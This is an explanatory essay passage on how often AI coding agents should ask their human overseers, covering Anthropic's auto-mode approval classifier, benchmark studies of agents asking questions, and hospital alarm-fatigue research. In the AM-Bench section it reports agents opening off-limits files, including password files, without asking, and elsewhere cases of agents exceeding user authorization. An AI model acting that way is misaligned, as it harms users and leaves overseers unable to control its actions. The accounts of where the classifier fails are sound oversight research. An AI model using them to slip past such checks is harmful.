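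Frequent prompts also led users to switch the checks off, so a threshold that triggers too many queries can leave the overseer receiving none. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. A classifier now handles most approvals. File reads and other harmless actions skip the classifier, as do edits inside the project folder. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer route. The system goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

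The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reviews what the first flags. In the tester experiment, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that it allowed. Anthropic also measured the classifier's errors on real actions.

| | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions missed |
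|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 actions in the work of Anthropic's own staff. The second comes from only 52 cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorized, so the 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorize overwriting the project's history. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, the classifier missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped.

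Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that the agent works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. Auto mode also seems safer. Among sessions that Anthropic's monitoring had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

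### Prompts about risk and questions about uncertainty

A permission prompt depends on what a command could do, while a clarifying question depends on how unsure the agent is. An agent may have to ask before deleting a folder even when it is confident that nobody needs it. Sometimes it is unsure which of two chart colours the user would prefer, though either would do.

The cost rule from the first section accounts for both by multiplying the cost of an error by how much more likely the teacher is to be right than the learner. Suppose a query takes 1 minute and the user is right 98% of the time. If the agent is 60% sure of the chart colour and a wrong choice takes 2 minutes to fix, asking saves an average of 2 × 0.38 = 0.76 minutes, which is less than the query takes. If the agent is 97% sure about deleting the folder and a mistake would take 1,000 minutes to repair, asking saves an average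 of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 minutes. A threshold on uncertainty alone would make the agent ask about the chart colour instead of the folder.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude Code stopped to ask questions with how often users interrupted it, across about 500,000 sessions. The agent stopped to ask more often, and the gap grew with the complexity of the task. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as users interrupted, according to the study's summary posted on a CFA UK forum.

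Uncertainty about the request explains only some of these stops. The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%), clarifying a vague request (13%), asking for passwords or access (12%) and getting approval (11%). Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and the agent could probably have asked about some of these points first. The study doesn't measure how many of the agent's questions were needless, and Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

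### Do agents ask when the instructions are incomplete?

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with versions of 48 computer tasks that left out the goal, some context or a constraint. It ran five models with four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. Each row below averages 2,880 runs.

| What the instructions left out | Runs in which the agent asked | Task finished | Task finished within the rules |
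|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 31.8% | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 15.6% | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| A constraint, such as which files are off limits | 4.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The agents asked least often when a constraint was missing. An agent without a goal soon gets stuck, but one that doesn't know a file is off limits can open it and finish the job. The user receives completed work with no sign that anything went wrong. The zero in the last column partly reflects the design, since the agents had to obey rules that nobody had told them. Even so, some violations involved opening files of passwords or other secrets, which a careful contractor would probably have asked about first. Requiring the agent to ask before risky actions could catch these cases, which a threshold on its uncertainty would mostly miss.

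The harness had a large effect on how often agents asked. Averaged over all the incomplete versions, the same five models asked in 26.6% of runs with a harness called NullClaw and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. Anyone who tunes a query threshold for one harness should therefore check it again after moving to another.

A coding agent that asks more questions doesn't necessarily ask better ones. Trinh and colleagues tested four models from early 2026 on programming tasks with missing details. On database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing details, and 55% of its questions were relevant. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked about 59% of the details, but only 36% of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on these tasks, asking about 61% of the details, with 54% of its questions relevant. On general software tasks, none of the four models asked about more than 37% of the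 missing details.

### How people respond to false alarms

Laboratory experiments show how quickly false alarms can reduce people's responses. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter. The other 10% responded to all alarms or to none.

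Real alarms can be much less reliable than that. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses in a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. They then measured how long nurses who were out of the room took to respond to potentially critical alarms, and compared this with the number of needless alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

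| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The slowdown on the ward came mainly from a few very late responses. The median response was slightly faster after 80 or more needless alarms (8.3 minutes) than after fewer than 30 (9.8 minutes), but a quarter of the responses took longer than 57 minutes. The sample was also too small to adjust for other causes, such as the possibility that nurses whose patients set off many alarms are busier.

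A larger 2017 study by Bonafide's team did not find the same pattern. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the number of alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms needed action, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. The researchers suggest that long-term exposure to needless alarms may matter more than recent exposure. If they are right, a teacher who has spent months dismissing needless queries may stay inattentive for some time after a better threshold reduces them.

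The 2017 study also found that response time rose by 15% for each hour of a nurse's shift. If the increase compounds, a nurse takes about three times as long to respond after eight hours as at the start.

### When clinicians override warnings

Hospital software that warns doctors about unsafe prescriptions provides another measure of attention, because it records whether the doctor overrides each warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. An override rate therefore has the same limitation as the approval rate for permission prompts. It can be high because doctors ignore good warnings or because they correctly dismiss bad ones.

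Two studies of drug interaction warnings suggest different explanations for why prescribers override them. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings that the software classed as "very severe". Pharmacists made a recommendation in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, which suggests that most of the warnings were needless. The clinics in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* had screened out many unimportant warnings, and doctors there accepted 40% of the rest. The researchers sampled overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 32% inappropriate. Some of these put patients at risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

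The studies used different standards, and the second deliberately looked at the people who overrode warnings most often. Still, they suggest that screening makes people more likely to accept a warning but doesn't ensure that they read every one.

### How many errors survive

When errors are rare, most queries can be needless, as the first section showed. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) point out in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that the same is often true of warnings, even when the detector is very sensitive.

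Suppose a learner makes 1,000 decisions and 20 are wrong. A gate with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 18 of the 20 errors and 98 of the 980 correct decisions. The teacher receives 116 alerts, and about one in six points to an actual error.

Two errors get through because the gate does not flag them. If the teacher catches 95% of the 18 flagged errors, another 0.9 get through, for a total of 2.9. If tiredness cuts the catch rate to 70%, 5.4 of the flagged errors get through and the total rises to 7.4, about two and a half times as many, even though the gate has not changed.

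A stricter gate, with a higher query threshold, would raise fewer alerts. Suppose it has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity.

| | Lower threshold (90%, 90%) | Higher threshold (80%, 97%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 116 | 45 |
| Warranted alerts | 18 | 16 |
| Surviving errors if the teacher catches 95% | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| Surviving errors if the teacher catches 70% | 7.4 | 8.8 |

If the teacher always catches the same share of flagged errors, the lower threshold is always better, so the higher one is better only if having fewer alerts keeps the teacher attentive. For example, a teacher who catches 95% of flagged errors with 45 alerts but only 70% with 116 will let 4.8 errors through with the higher threshold and 7.4 with the lower one.

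The number of errors caught is proportional to sensitivity multiplied by the teacher's catch rate. Raising the threshold therefore catches more errors when the teacher's catch rate rises by a larger factor than sensitivity falls. In this example, the higher threshold catches more errors if 116 alerts would push the teacher's catch rate below 0.80 × 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 84%.

The threshold can be set too high. If the system flags only 60% of errors, eight get through even if the teacher catches every flagged one, which is a worse result than the lower threshold gives with a tired teacher.

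If people match their responses to the reliability of the alerts, as most of the students did, the case for fewer alerts is much stronger. Of the 116 alerts, 16% are warranted, so a teacher who responds this way would examine 16% of them. If the teacher picks those at random and catches every error among them, that is about 2.8 errors. With the higher threshold, 35% of the alerts are warranted, and examining 35% of them catches about 5.6 errors. This model is pessimistic, because a teacher who can see the proposed action doesn't have to choose at random.

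The same calculation applies to the two stages of Anthropic's classifier, if we assume that 20 of 1,000 actions are harmful and every alert goes to a person. The first stage alone would raise about 102 alerts and flag 18.7 of the harmful actions. Both stages together would raise about 21 alerts and flag 16.6. The person would catch more harmful actions with the shorter list if the longer one reduced their catch rate by more than 11%. In the tester experiment, the catch rate fell by about 70% between the early prompts and those after the fiftieth. That experiment compared early and late prompts rather than long and short lists, but the drop was so large that the shorter list would probably be better.

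To apply this to a real system, an organisation needs to measure its own teachers' catch rate. It can do this as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing teachers a known error that can't do any damage and recording whether they stop it.

### When the teacher is asked too rarely

When an agent sends very few queries, its teacher can lose *situational awareness*, the term researchers who study human error use for an operator's grasp of what a system is doing and is likely to do next. Answering frequent queries maintains some of this awareness. After an hour without any, the teacher may have to work out what the agent has done before judging its next step.

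Coding agents are working alone for longer. In the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's turns, the time the agent worked before stopping grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before auto mode became the default. Suppose the teacher needs 5 minutes to catch up on the agent's work and 1 minute to answer its question, and is right 98% of the time. If an error takes 20 minutes to fix, asking saves time on average only when the agent's chance of being right is below 0.98 − 6/20 = 0.68. For a teacher who is already up to date, the cutoff is 0.93. If the teacher catches up too hastily and is right only 90% of the time, the cutoff falls to 0.60.

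The cost rule can therefore make queries steadily rarer. When the system seldom asks, the teacher answers more slowly and less reliably, which seems to justify asking even less often. The rule doesn't count the benefit of keeping the teacher informed for later decisions. Short progress reports could provide some of that benefit without requiring a decision.

Some users stay involved without approving each step. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, though it notes that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Interruptions can catch mistakes that an agent makes confidently, without asking, as the teacher's corrections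 did in Chernova and Veloso's driving experiment.

People seem to be less involved in more complicated work. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude estimated these figures, and Anthropic treats them as upper bounds. They don't measure what people understood, so they show only that people have less opportunity to keep track of complex work.

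### Grouping, timing and explaining queries

Grouping several decisions into one review can reduce interruptions while keeping the overseer involved. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People seem to examine plans more closely, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. The figures don't show whether plan reviews catch dangerous actions more often.

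An agent can also group its questions before it starts work. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks based on real freelance software projects worth at least $4,000 each. The agent could inspect the client's files and ask a simulated client any number of questions, but only before it began writing code. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, delivered software that passed every test on 67% of the tasks. In the original conversations between clients and freelancers, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded period. Early questions can therefore cover many of the missing requirements, but clients disclosed nearly a third of them later.

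An agent that asks too early misses problems that become visible only during the work. When Trinh and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 ask questions but not explore the database, its questions covered 11% of the missing details, compared with 61% when it could also explore. A sensible compromise is to let the agent explore first, ask its questions together, and interrupt later only if a new problem could change the result.

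Training can also reduce the number of questions. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask only about things that affect the task and that the user is likely to know. In tests with a simulated user, the model matched GPT-5's success rate with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1. Better timing had a similar benefit in Jiang and colleagues' study of robot alerts.

Showing why the system is asking may also help. In the 2015 study, the alarm messages on nurses' phones gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so nurses could not tell from the message whether the problem was a loose sensor or a failing heart. In the 2017 study, nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms, so they did distinguish between alarms when they could recognize an emergency. Neither study tested explanations directly.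 A coding agent's prompt could state what the command might destroy, or which two readings of the instructions the agent can't choose between.

A single rule can produce a large share of the needless alerts. At the teaching hospital, one combination of blood thinners accounted for 49.8% of the "very severe" warnings. Refining that rule could remove up to half of the interruptions without changing any other threshold. Developers of a coding agent could find similar rules by recording which kinds of query the teacher almost always approves, though they should check a sample of those approvals before removing the prompt.

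Training the people who respond has had a smaller effect. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* tested a guide for nurses in intensive care. It counted a response as effective if a nurse checked the alarm and dealt with its cause or told a doctor. The share of alarms that received an effective response rose from 38.9% to 46.9%, so nurses still silenced, delayed or ignored more than half.
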